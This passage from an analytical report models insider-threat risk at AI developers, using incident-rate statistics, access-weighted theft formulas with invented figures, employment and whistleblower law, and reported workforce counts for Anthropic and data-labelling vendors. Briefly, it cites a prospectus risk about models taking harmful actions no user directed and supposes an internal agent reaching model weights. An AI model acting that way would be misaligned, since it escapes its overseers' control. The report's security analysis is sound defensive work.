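These rates are only a rough guide to the risk from malicious insiders, because they include accidental leaks and whistleblowers. Grimes also used only secrets that were exposed, which raises his estimates, and deliberately high headcounts, which lower them. His highest rate is 60 times his lowest, a larger difference than the 25-fold difference in headcount between the two groups, so an absolute figure for the risk is hardly worth quoting. Comparisons between the groups are more reliable, because at any low value of p, the group of 2,500 is close to 25 times as likely to have an incident as the group of 100.

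### Dividing by the wrong number of people

Grimes wanted a minimum value for p, so for PRISM he used the NSA's total staff of 30,000, although he thought far fewer people knew about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, his method would give a value 30 times as high. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, was a contractor, so a count of NSA staff may not have included him.

An AI developer is more likely to overestimate its rate of insider incidents than to underestimate it, by dividing the number of incidents by a payroll that leaves out most of the people with access. Three incidents in a year among 5,000 listed employees give an apparent rate of 6 in 10,000. If 50,000 people had access, and they caused only those three incidents, the true rate was 0.6 in 10,000.

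The error cancels out if the company uses the same figure of 5,000 to forecast its own incidents, because 6 in 10,000 applied to 5,000 again gives three. The error matters when someone applies the rate to another group. For 80 people with access to a model's weights, the wrong rate gives a 4.7 per cent chance of an incident in a year, while the right one gives 0.5 per cent.

The incidents and the headcount also have to cover the same people. A company that lists only its employees may hear only about incidents that employees cause. If the other 45,000 people caused 27 incidents that it never recorded, the rate would be 6 in 10,000 after all. Chance adds uncertainty too, because a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 incidents a year.

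Some published rates use even less suitable denominators. A Cato Institute commentary estimates the chance that someone born in China would commit espionage at about 1 in 404,000 a year. This rate covers residents, most of whom never had access to secrets, so it can't tell us the rate among people who do.

### What a clean record shows

If a developer has had no known insider incidents, statisticians' rule of three can still put an upper limit on p, the chance of an incident per person-year. After n person-years with no incidents, p is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The chance of no incidents in n person-years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

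If 100 people have gone three years without an incident, those 300 person-years are only enough to conclude that each person's annual chance of causing one is probably below 1 in 100. At that upper limit, the group would still have a 63 per cent chance of an incident in the next year. The group would need 30 years without an incident to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000.

Only 30 of the invented company's 1,000 employees can read the weights. Over three years, that makes 90 person-years, which puts the limit on their rate at about 3 in 100. Counting all 1,000 employees would make the limit appear to be 1 in 1,000.

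All of this assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. If only one theft in ten is detected, the limit on the true rate is ten times higher. *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020), a survey of methods for detecting insiders, notes that organisations report few of the insider attacks that occur, partly for lack of evidence. Detection can also be slow. Most of the offenders that Jaros and colleagues studied were active for less than two years, and nearly all for less than ten, but the study could not include anyone who was still undetected. According to Herbig's report, John Walker, a US Navy radioman, spied for 20 years before he was caught.

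A record with no known incidents can set an upper bound on p if there is a reasonable estimate of how many incidents go unnoticed. It can't show that p is zero, and it is no evidence about a vendor's staff if the vendor wouldn't tell the developer about an incident.

### Recruitment and other links between people

The simple model assumes that people become insider threats independently of one another, which fits some cases better than others. In Herbig's study, 60 per cent of the 67 recent offenders volunteered and the other 40 per cent were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 60 per cent of that second group, and family or friends recruited the rest. States also place people in jobs. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT work at American companies. One campaign can involve several people at the same employer.

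Suppose that in an average decade a state tries to recruit a developer's staff in only one year. In that year each person has a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing, and in the other nine nobody does anything wrong. Each person's average risk is still 1 in 1,000 a year, but the results are different:

| | 100 people, independent | 100 people, one campaign a decade | 2,500 people, independent | 2,500 people, one campaign a decade |
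|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one bad actor in a year | 9.5% | 6.3% | 92% | 10% |
| At least two bad actors in a year | 0.5% | 2.6% | 71% | 10% |

In this version of the model, bad actors appear in the same years, so most years have none. For the group of 2,500, the chance of at least one falls from 92 to 10 per cent. But for the group of 100, the chance of two is more than five times higher than in the simple model, and two people who work for the same intelligence service don't need to find each other. If the main threat is a state, two-person authorisation is therefore weaker in a small group than the simple model implies.

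A recruiter can also choose whom to approach. A group of 2,500 probably includes more people with debts or grievances than a group of 100, so it may be easier to recruit from even if its average member is equally honest. Copies of one AI model are even less independent of one another than recruits are, because they can all share the same flaw.

### Whether the headcount matters

An obvious objection to all this is that the number of people matters less than what each of them can do. Thousands of data workers who can only type questions into a model may pose less risk of theft than a few engineers who can copy its weights. A weighted version of the formula can test this. Divide everyone with access into groups, and let N₁ be the number of people in group 1, p₁ the annual probability that one of them attempts a theft, and s₁ the probability that an attempt succeeds. If people act independently,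 the probability of at least one successful theft is:

1 − [(1 − p₁s₁)^N₁ × (1 − p₂s₂)^N₂ × …]

The value of p may differ between groups, but it is hard to measure. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Each guard was about six times as likely to steal as any other employee if guards were 10 per cent of the staff, but no more likely if they were 41 per cent.

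The value of s depends on a person's access and on monitoring. The authorities intercepted a quarter of the recent offenders in Herbig's data before they passed on any information. The real proportion is probably lower, because the data leave out spies who were never caught. Monitoring also has to keep up with the number of people. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a guard force in which infiltration becomes more likely as hiring outpaces supervision. Security improves at first and then gets worse. The simulation shows how this could happen, but its numbers are assumptions.

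The table applies this to the invented company. It uses a 1 in 1,000 chance that each person will try to steal the weights in a given year. That figure and the chances of success are also invented.

| Access | People | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Can read the weights | 35 | 50% | 0.0175 |
| Can touch the servers | 45 | 10% | 0.0045 |
| Can only query the model | 1,365 | 0.1% | 0.0014 |
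| Total | 1,445 | | 0.0234 |

The weighted formula gives a 2.3 per cent chance of theft in a year, compared with 76 per cent if the simple formula is applied to all 1,445 people. The objection is therefore right about the total headcount, because people who can only query the model make up 94 per cent of the group but account for about 6 per cent of the expected thefts. Halving their number would barely change the chance of theft, while halving the number who can read the weights would reduce it by more than a third.

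The number of people in the more powerful groups matters as much as their access, because the formula multiplies the two. Five of the people who can read the weights and all 45 who can touch the servers are not on the payroll. These people and the outsiders who can query the model account for about a third of the expected thefts.

The size of the query-only group also matters if its members have more access than they appear to. For example, an internal AI agent might be able to reach the weights on a user's behalf. If this raised the success rate of the group's theft attempts from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, the group would account for as many expected thefts as the people who can read the weights directly.

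The table covers only theft of the weights. *NC3 Insider Threats*, a Nautilus Institute study of nuclear command systems, uses the common definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequence. To compare different kinds of harm, a developer would multiply the expected number of incidents in each group by the damage one incident would do. Data workers who read confidential instructions might then add a lot to the risk of losing training methods, even though they add little to the risk of losing the weights.

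## Employment law, disclosure rules and the headcounts developers publish

Any estimate of insider risk requires a count of people, and the easiest count to find is the headcount a developer publishes. That figure usually covers only employees. Employment law determines who counts as an employee, and it developed to settle disputes about wages, taxes, benefits and union rights. A court deciding whether someone is an employee may consider who supplied their laptop, but it has no reason to consider whether they can use it to access a model's weights.

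### Who counts as an employee

Most American tests of whether someone is an employee start with the company's control over the work. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that where a federal law has no useful definition of "employee", courts should consider the hiring company's right to control how the work is done. They look at who provides the tools, where the person works, how long the relationship lasts, who chooses the hours, how the company pays and whether the work is part of its regular business. No single factor is decisive. Federal minimum-wage law uses a broader test, based on whether the worker depends economically on the company or is really running a separate business.

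California wage law, for most purposes, treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. Lawyers call this the ABC test, and the state legislature has exempted many occupations from it.

Suppose a freelancer in California writes practice questions for an unreleased chatbot, working at home on her own schedule. Under the control test, she might well be a contractor. The ABC test would require the developer to argue that producing training data is outside an AI company's usual business, which would be difficult. She could therefore be an employee under one law and a contractor under another, even though her access to the developer's systems is the same.

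Vendors' staff raise a different problem. Many of them are plainly employees, so the dispute is about whose employees they are.

### Joint employment and Google's contract staff

Two companies can be joint employers of the same worker. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that oversees union elections and bargaining, has changed its test for joint employment several times. Under its 2020 rule, a company is a joint employer only if it exercises substantial, direct and immediate control over at least one essential term of the job, such as pay, hours, hiring or supervision. A 2023 rule would have made indirect control or an unused contractual right to control sufficient, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2024 before it took effect.

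The best-known case in the technology industry involves workers on YouTube Music in Austin, Texas. They were employed by Cognizant, an outsourcing company, but wanted to bargain with Google as well. In March 2023, an NLRB regional director ruled that Google was a joint employer, citing its control over matters such as benefits, hours and supervision. The workers voted 41 to 0 for a union the next month. The Board upheld the ruling under the stricter 2020 rule and, in January 2024, ordered both companies to bargain. Google's contract with Cognizant then ended and the workers lost their jobs. An appeals court later dismissed the dispute as moot without deciding whether the Board was right.

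A second group worked for Accenture, a consulting company, and wrote help pages and other material for Google. Some had worked on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A regional director again found that Google and Accenture jointly employed the workers, and the group voted to unionize in November 2023.

Neither ruling moved anyone onto Google's payroll. A joint employer has to bargain over the terms it controls, but the vendor still pays the workers, and they don't appear in the developer's published headcount.

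### Whether fear of these rulings keeps contractors out of staff systems

Wong (2018), in the Guardian's *Revealed: Google's 'two-tier' workforce training document*, described internal Google guidance on how employees should treat temps, vendors and contractors, whom the company calls TVCs. The guidance discouraged employees from giving TVCs company T-shirts or inviting them to all-hands meetings. Wong concluded that Google was worried about leaks, and especially about being found to be a joint employer of these workers.

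This separation can affect safety. In a public letter in December 2018, a group of TVCs wrote that during the shooting at YouTube's offices that April, Google had sent live security updates only to its own employees. In 2024 Google stopped requiring its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. Such requirements help workers, but a labour board can also treat them as evidence that the client controls pay and benefits.

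Microsoft's history shows why companies worry that freelancers will be classed as employees, and also that distinguishing them from staff may not help much. In the late 1980s the company used freelancers who worked beside its staff, often for years. They had card keys to the buildings, but badges of a different colour and a different kind of email address. The tax authorities still classed them as employees. In *Vizcaino v. Microsoft*, a federal appeals court held that they could claim a place in the employees' share-purchase plan, and Microsoft agreed in 2000 to pay $97 million to settle.

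In 2014 Microsoft limited outside staff to 18 months' access to its buildings and network, followed by a break of at least six months. The company said it did this to protect confidential information. The limit also makes it harder for someone to argue that a temporary job has become permanent, and it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered. But the limit increases turnover, so more people leave knowing something confidential.

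The law discourages companies from supervising a contractor much more than from giving one a login. The 2020 rule includes directing a contractor's daily work among its essential terms, but not access to a computer system. A cautious developer can therefore give a vendor's engineer access to its code while leaving training, discipline and line management to the vendor. This arrangement is bad for security because the developer's personnel system may have no record of the engineer, and if the vendor forgets to report a departure, the login stays active after the engineer has left.

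Developers' fear of being ruled joint employers probably keeps some contractors out of staff meetings, directories and training. The evidence that it also keeps them away from sensitive systems is much weaker, because developers have good security reasons to restrict that access anyway. Most of the evidence about the legal motive also comes from two large companies and predates the current AI boom.

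### The EU Platform Work Directive

EU Directive 2024/2831 covers people who get their work through an app or website. It requires each member state to create a legal presumption that such a person is the platform's employee where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them. A platform that disagrees must prove that the person is not its employee. The directive leaves the meaning of "control" to national law and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

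The EU set 2 December 2026 as the deadline for putting the directive into national law. For contracts that began before that date and are still running, the presumption applies only from then on. A worker's position in practice depends on national legislation, so the deadline alone doesn't show that the presumption is working in every member state.

The directive's definition of a platform is broad enough to include many data-labelling services. It covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor the people doing it or make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online, but it must be done in the EU, so the directive doesn't protect someone labelling data in Nairobi or Manila, even if the customer is in Paris.

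If the presumption holds, the worker normally becomes an employee of the platform, so an AI developer that buys labelled data from the platform can still leave that worker out of its own headcount.

The reporting rules may be more useful for counting people. Platforms must tell the authorities and workers' representatives how many people regularly work through them, what their contractual status is, how long they work on average and which intermediaries are involved. Most platforms must update this information every six months. The directive doesn't require them to publish the numbers or break them down by customer, so an outsider still couldn't work out how many people had handled one developer's data.

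### What securities rules require

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its workforce if the information is material to understanding its business. This duty comes from Item 101 of Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Since November 2020, Item 101 has asked for a description of "human capital resources", including "the number of persons employed by the registrant" (the company that files).

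The SEC chose not to define human capital and declined to require separate figures for full-time, part-time and contingent workers, though some investors had asked for them. In September 2023 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended requiring that breakdown, but its recommendations do not bind the SEC. A company can therefore satisfy the rule by reporting only its total number of employees. It may have to discuss contractors if they matter to the business, but the rule does not specifically require it to report how many it uses.

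Other SEC rules define the word "employee" for their own purposes, and the results differ:

| Rule | Purpose | Contractors | Former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation S-K, Item 101 | Describing the workforce to investors | No separate count required | No count required |
| Regulation S-K, Item 402 | Comparing the chief executive's pay with the median employee's | Left out if an unrelated company employs them and sets their pay | Left out |
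| Form S-8 | Registering shares for staff | Individual consultants and advisers included, with conditions | Included for some awards |

Someone can be an "employee" under the rules for issuing shares but not under the rules for reporting pay. These differences are reasonable because each rule has its own purpose, but none of the rules is meant to count the people who could copy a trade secret.

The closest rule is Item 106, on cybersecurity. In its annual report, a listed company must say whether it has processes to oversee and identify risks from its use of outside service providers. It does not have to name the providers or say how many of their staff have access to its systems.

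### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's stock-market listing produced the most detailed official information so far about the size of a specialist AI developer. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the company filed a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, amended it confidentially five times, and filed a public registration statement, known as an S-1, on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November filled in most of the missing financial figures, and another on 10 November set a price range for the shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

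Anthropic's registration statement gives about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, also gives about 5,300, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) repeats the figure after the November amendments. All three use the word "employee" or count revenue per employee, so the 5,300 is probably a payroll figure that excludes any contractors and vendors' staff.

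At least 4,360 of those 5,300 people, or 82 per cent, must have joined within the previous 21 months, leaving aside anyone who left and came back. The share is higher if any of the original 940 have left. This affects the calculations in the previous section because a company that grows this quickly has few person-years of experience from which to estimate how often its employees cause incidents. It has also had to vet thousands of new people in under two years.

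IBTimes UK reports that the rules on when insiders may sell Anthropic shares cover directors, officers, and certain current or former employees and consultants. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), however, reserves a special class of voting shares, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. Share ownership is a poor guide to access, because a former employee may have kept shares for years after losing a login, and a vendor's engineer with access to the servers may own none.

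The filing's most discussed staffing figure is revenue per employee. thezvi puts it at over $6.6 million, based on $35 billion of revenue in the 12 months to September. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $1.4 million for the year before. Like a rate of insider incidents, the figure depends on who is counted in the denominator. If Anthropic had as many outside workers per employee as the invented company in the first section, its workforce would be about 16,600 and its revenue per worker about $2.1 million. Nobody outside the company knows how many outside workers it has per employee, so comparisons of revenue per employee between developers may partly reflect how much labour each one buys from vendors.

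AI agents complicate the comparison further. According to the amended filing, as reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Since April, the value of the company's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, had exceeded its monthly personnel expenses, excluding share-based pay.

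A separate report by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, used the company's employment records and usage data. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, agents directed by employees were working about six times as many hours as people by August, and 19 times as many in research. These hours can't be converted into a number of agents or accounts, but they show that a growing share of the activity on Anthropic's systems comes from agents, which no headcount includes.

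The same report found that technical staff had fallen from 61 to 56 per cent of employees in a year, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Fifty-six per cent of 5,300 people would be roughly 3,000. That helps somewhat in estimating how many people might need access to code, but not all technical staff work on models, and some people in sales and finance now build software with Claude.

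Mint counts 88 risk factors across 93 pages of the prospectus. The first concerns Anthropic's own models, including harmful actions "that no user or third party directed". It gives investors more information about why a model might need monitoring than about how many people monitor it.

### How the published figures compare

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so it now has to file annual reports, as Alphabet and Meta do. The Alphabet and Meta headcounts below come from their last annual reports, but they cover much larger businesses. The OpenAI figure comes from press reports, because the company was still privately held and did not have to publish one.

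| Company | Date | Headcount | Who is included | Can the AI unit be separated? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Employees | Yes, the company is the developer |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Employees, as reported by the press | Yes, the company is the developer |
| Alphabet | 31 December 2025 | about 190,800 | Employees of the whole group | No, Google DeepMind is within the total |
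| Meta | 31 December 2025 | about 78,900 | Employees of the whole group | No, its AI laboratory is within the total |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Around June 2026 | 22,000 | All employees, but unclear whether xAI's are included | No |

The SpaceX figure is the weakest. It comes from Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on CNN and gives the figure while discussing how many employees became millionaires when the company went public. SpaceX had merged with xAI earlier in the year, and xAI had previously merged with the social network X. Even a total that included xAI would mix rocket engineers, content moderators and AI researchers. A separate xAI figure wouldn't be comparable with Anthropic's either, because xAI has employed many of its data workers directly, while other developers get most of theirs through vendors.

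Companies registered in the United Kingdom must state their average number of employees in their accounts, so the accounts of Google DeepMind's main British company give a partial count of Alphabet's AI workforce. The figure covers only people with contracts of service, which excludes freelancers and agency staff. It also excludes researchers employed by Google's American companies.

Ownership also complicates headcounts. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data-labelling vendor, in 2025, and Scale's chief executive went to run Meta's AI work. Because Meta holds only a minority stake, its headcount excludes Scale's employees, however closely the two companies work together. Buying the whole company would have added them to Meta's headcount without giving anyone new access to Meta's systems.

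Google is the only company in the table for which a reasonably direct count of outside workers has become public, and that count is old. Wakabayashi (2019), in the New York Times article *Google's Shadow Work Force*, reported from an internal document that Google had about 121,000 temps and contractors and 102,000 full-time employees in March 2019. Full-time employees therefore made up about 46 per cent of the total. The 121,000 included people such as cafeteria staff and security guards, and the figure cannot reliably be used to estimate how many contractors Google has now or how many work on AI.

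Alphabet's annual reports have since described its use of outside companies for work such as customer support and content moderation, but haven't given the number of outside workers. The 2019 ratio isn't a sound basis for estimating that number today, because seven years of layoffs, new products and changes in outsourcing may have changed the ratio. Applying it to today's 190,800 employees would give about 226,000 outside workers.

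### Counts from professional profiles

Analysts often fill these gaps with profiles from professional networks such as LinkedIn. The profiles are available throughout the year, include job titles and locations, and can help identify people who work on AI within a larger group. They also list former employers, which makes them one of the few public ways to estimate how many people have left a developer. Some freelancers name the developer as their client, so analysts can find workers missing from published headcounts.

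Vendors' staff usually name the vendor as their employer on their profiles. A confidentiality agreement may forbid them to name the client, and a person doing sensitive work may have no profile. Counts based on profiles can also be too high, because people forget to update their profiles after leaving and anyone can claim a job they never had. False profiles are a particular concern here because North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get jobs, as the previous section mentioned.

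Early figures for Anthropic show that unofficial headcounts are hard to reconcile, however they were produced. Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the team at about 950 in November 2024, close to the 940 in the filing for the end of that year. Contrary Research also gives 1,097 employees "as of 2025", with no month, and calls this a 471 per cent increase since 2022.

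That percentage implies about 190 employees in 2022. But *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha, apparently written in late 2023) reports that Anthropic grew from 85 people at the start of that year to 300. Either one of the two starting figures is wrong or they count different people. The 1,097 figure could still be right for some day in early 2025, when the company was growing past that size. Staff numbers grew more than fivefold in 21 months, so a headcount is nearly useless without a date.

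Even a perfect set of profiles would list only people and their jobs. Finding out which of them could access a model requires the developer's own account records, which a later section covers.

### Who can safely report a security fault

A worker's legal status also affects whether a security problem gets reported. A contractor may be the first to notice a shared password or an unguarded copy of a model's weights. Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from punishing people for certain reports, but these laws differ in whom they protect.

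California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the narrowest definition compared here. It protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53 leaves them out and doesn't mention former staff.

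SB 53 protects covered employees who report a reasonable belief that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights and follow what they publish, so a security engineer who reports that the company has ignored its own rules should be protected. A researcher on another team who reports the same failure might not count as a covered employee, because assessing such risks isn't part of the job. California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report violations of the law, could still protect the researcher.

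New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety duties on frontier developers but has no whistleblower protection of its own. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is not specific to AI, provides much of that protection. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2022 its definition of "employee" has included former employees and individual independent contractors, so in practice freelancers are better protected in New York than under SB 53.

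The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was introduced in Congress in May 2025 but has not passed, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It also addresses theft by defining an "AI security vulnerability" to include a lapse in security that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology. A person reporting such a vulnerability wouldn't have to show that the company had broken another law.

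The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers the widest range of people, including the self-employed, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff and, expressly, anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the act, including breaches of its requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models keep those models secure.

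| Law | Independent contractors | Vendors' employees | Former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Not mentioned |
| New York, RAISE Act | No protection in the act; general law covers them | No protection in the act; general law protects them from their own employer | No protection in the act; general law covers them |
| Proposed federal act | Covered | Unclear against the developer | Covered |
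| EU whistleblower directive | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Anthropic's stock market listing added another legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report certain kinds of fraud at listed companies, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. For example, if Anthropic misled shareholders about the security of its models and a vendor dismissed one of its engineers for reporting it, the engineer could use the Act. The Act wouldn't cover a report of an ordinary security fault with no suspected fraud or breach of SEC rules.

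At the invented company, 80 people can read the weights or touch the servers that hold them. Thirty of them are employees, and SB 53 could protect only those whose jobs include managing the relevant risks. The other 50, five vendor engineers and 45 data-centre staff, would have to rely on other laws. If all 80 worked in the EU, they could all be eligible to report a breach of the AI Act.

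## Surveys and estimates of the data workforce

Data workers are probably the largest group missing from developers' published headcounts, and they are hard to count because developers rarely deal with them directly.

### From the developer to the worker

A developer that wants people to compare two chatbot answers usually pays a vendor to organise the work. The vendor may recruit through its own platform, as Scale AI does through Remotasks and Outlier, or pass the job to a subcontractor with an office of salaried staff. According to Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), Scale matches people to the tasks its customers request, collects their work and supplies customers with the labelled data. Customers may not learn who produced it.

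Each company in this chain keeps the records it needs for its own business. The developer has contracts, invoices and, if the work involves a live model, a log of requests to the endpoint. The vendor knows which accounts it paid. A subcontractor knows whom it employs but may send the vendor only finished tasks. The project can run without anyone combining these records into a full list of workers.

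Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, in *Making data work count* (2024), studied two outsourcing centres in India and found that counting tasks, hours and workers was part of the daily routine. But a developer can't get an accurate headcount by adding up its vendors' totals, because one person may work through several platforms and be counted more than once. To remove the duplicates, the developer would need names or other identifiers, which vendors have commercial and legal reasons not to share.

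Workers may not know whose model they are training, since projects often have code names. They also may not know which vendor they work for. The Wikipedia article *Surge AI* cites 2023 press reports that Surge, one of Scale's main competitors, appeared to own several separate work platforms, including one called Data Annotation.

### What vendors' numbers mean

Vendors and journalists may count everyone who has registered, everyone the vendor has ever paid, or everyone who works in a given week. The weekly number is the most useful for estimating how many people have access at one time, while the number ever paid is more useful for estimating how many know something confidential. The number registered is of little use for either estimate, because many people sign up and never get any work.

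Counts for Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to train models, differ widely. In November 2026 the company claimed more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Contrary Research reports that Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors during 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Exame's *Fundada por bolsistas, startup de IA já vale US$ 10 bilhões* (2025) put Mercor's "network" at just over 30,000 professionals. The two network figures are about a year apart and differ by a factor of nearly 170, so they almost certainly measure different things.

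None of these figures shows how many people work in a given week, but Mercor's payments to contractors allow a rough estimate. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, which would be $15.8 million a week. If the average contractor earned $45 an hour and worked 12 hours a week, about 29,000 people would be active in a typical week. At $90 an hour and 30 hours a week, the number would be about 5,900. The rates and hours are assumptions, though Mint describes one Mercor job that paid up to $45 an hour. On these assumptions, Mercor has between 170 and 850 registered experts for each person active in a typical week.

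Most of these people probably work on general-purpose models, because about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue came from companies that build them. Mercor's chief executive claims in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* that the company has produced training data and tests for "every frontier lab". He also claims more than 100 customers, but neither claim shows how many people worked for any one customer.

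The figures for Surge are even harder to interpret. The Wikipedia article gives about one million annotators in 2025, while Sacra's *Surge AI*, a profile for investors, gives about 50,000 contractors and 130 full-time employees. The larger figure might include everyone who registered and the smaller one only regular workers, but neither source defines its terms. Surge also faces a class action alleging that it misclassified its annotators as contractors, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025). A ruling against Surge could greatly increase its official employee count.

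Contrary Research says Scale has 240,000 people labelling data through Remotasks in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. The figure is undated and probably old, because Remotasks stopped serving Kenya in March 2024. The number of people Scale employs directly is also uncertain. Wikipedia's article *Scale AI* gives 1,200 employees in 2025. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Scale AI have?* gives 5,820 in June 2026, down 15 per cent from a year earlier, which implies nearly 6,900 in mid-2025. Revelio draws on online professional profiles, so its total may include contractors who name Scale as their employer.

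Turing, which supplies programmers and other experts, has advertised a network of about four million people, counting everyone who has registered. Google has said that it uses about 16,000 outside raters to assess its search results, many of whom may never see an unreleased AI model. Press reports in 2025 said that about 2,000 raters worked on Google's AI products through one contractor, GlobalLogic.

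| Company or group | Reported number | Date | What it probably counts |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Mercor | over 5 million | November 2026 | People registered |
| Mercor | 468,000 | February 2025 | Applicants evaluated |
| Mercor | over 30,000 | 2025 | People hired during the year |
| Surge AI | about 1 million | 2025 | Unclear, possibly people registered |
| Surge AI | about 50,000 | 2025 | Unclear, possibly regular workers |
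| Scale AI, through Remotasks | 240,000 | Undated | Unclear, possibly people registered |
| Turing | about 4 million | 2025 | People registered |
| Google's search raters | about 16,000 | Undated | Active raters, over an unclear period |
| Google's AI raters at GlobalLogic | about 2,000 | 2025 | People assigned to the work |

Adding these numbers together would be a mistake because they cover different periods, overlap by an unknown amount, and include many people who have never done any work for an AI developer.

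### What the studies can show about developers

The broadest estimate, from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (Datta et al., 2023), is that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work online. This includes designers, translators and software developers as well as data workers, so it doesn't measure how many people train AI models.

A more relevant estimate, from Oxford Economics, is that the data annotation industry provided paid work for nearly 200,000 people in the United States in 2024, plus 9,000 full-time jobs, after adjusting for people who use several platforms. Oxford Economics combined data from Scale with the midpoint of an estimate that put the American market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion. If the number of workers is proportional to revenue, the market range implies roughly 140,000 to 260,000 people. The industry also labels medical images and trains self-driving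 cars, so only some of these people work for developers of general-purpose models. Scale paid for the study and supplied some of its data, which is a reason for caution.

The study also surveyed a random selection of American annotators on Outlier by email in October 2025. Of the 914 people whose answers passed the quality checks, 84 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree and 94 per cent had other professional or academic activities. Among 831 who valued flexible hours, 198 also had a full-time job. A data worker may therefore have another employer, possibly one with an interest in the developer's confidential information. The survey didn't measure how often workers had such employers, and it may have missed people who had left Outlier or were too unhappy to reply.

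*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports on a survey in which 636 to 683 people answered each of the main questions. Three-quarters depended on platform work to pay their bills, and 83 per cent said that financial necessity was their main reason for doing it. They spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms.

When people work such short hours, counting them in full-time equivalents can make a workforce look smaller than it is. If the invented company's 2,000 data workers each worked 12.3 hours a week, they would do the work of 615 people on 40-hour weeks. A company reporting full-time equivalents would count 615 workers, although all 2,000 would have seen its material.

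Surveys of data workers rarely identify the developer the work is for. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes one that asked about this connection. In December 2025, researchers sent a five-minute questionnaire to data workers in Kenya through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, asking about pay, hours, graphic content and employment relationships with large technology companies. Answers about those relationships could show a link to a developer if the workers know who the client is. But people who join a collective's channel may differ from other data workers, so the survey can't give the total number of data workers for any developer.

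Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores companies out of ten on how they treat workers. The score covers pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and is based on interviews with workers and evidence from managers. One of Fairwork's 2023 reports examined Sama, a vendor whose staff in Kenya had labelled text for OpenAI. A Fairwork score can help a developer choose a vendor, and poor treatment may give workers a reason to leak or to leave, but the score doesn't measure how many people handled the developer's data.

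*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) uses the European Union's data protection law to investigate conditions in the industry. The law lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. A worker could use this right to find out which companies in a chain have a record of them, but each request covers only one person.

### What the Transparency Index asks

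The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford University and other institutions, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Three of them concern the people who produce training data. The company should:

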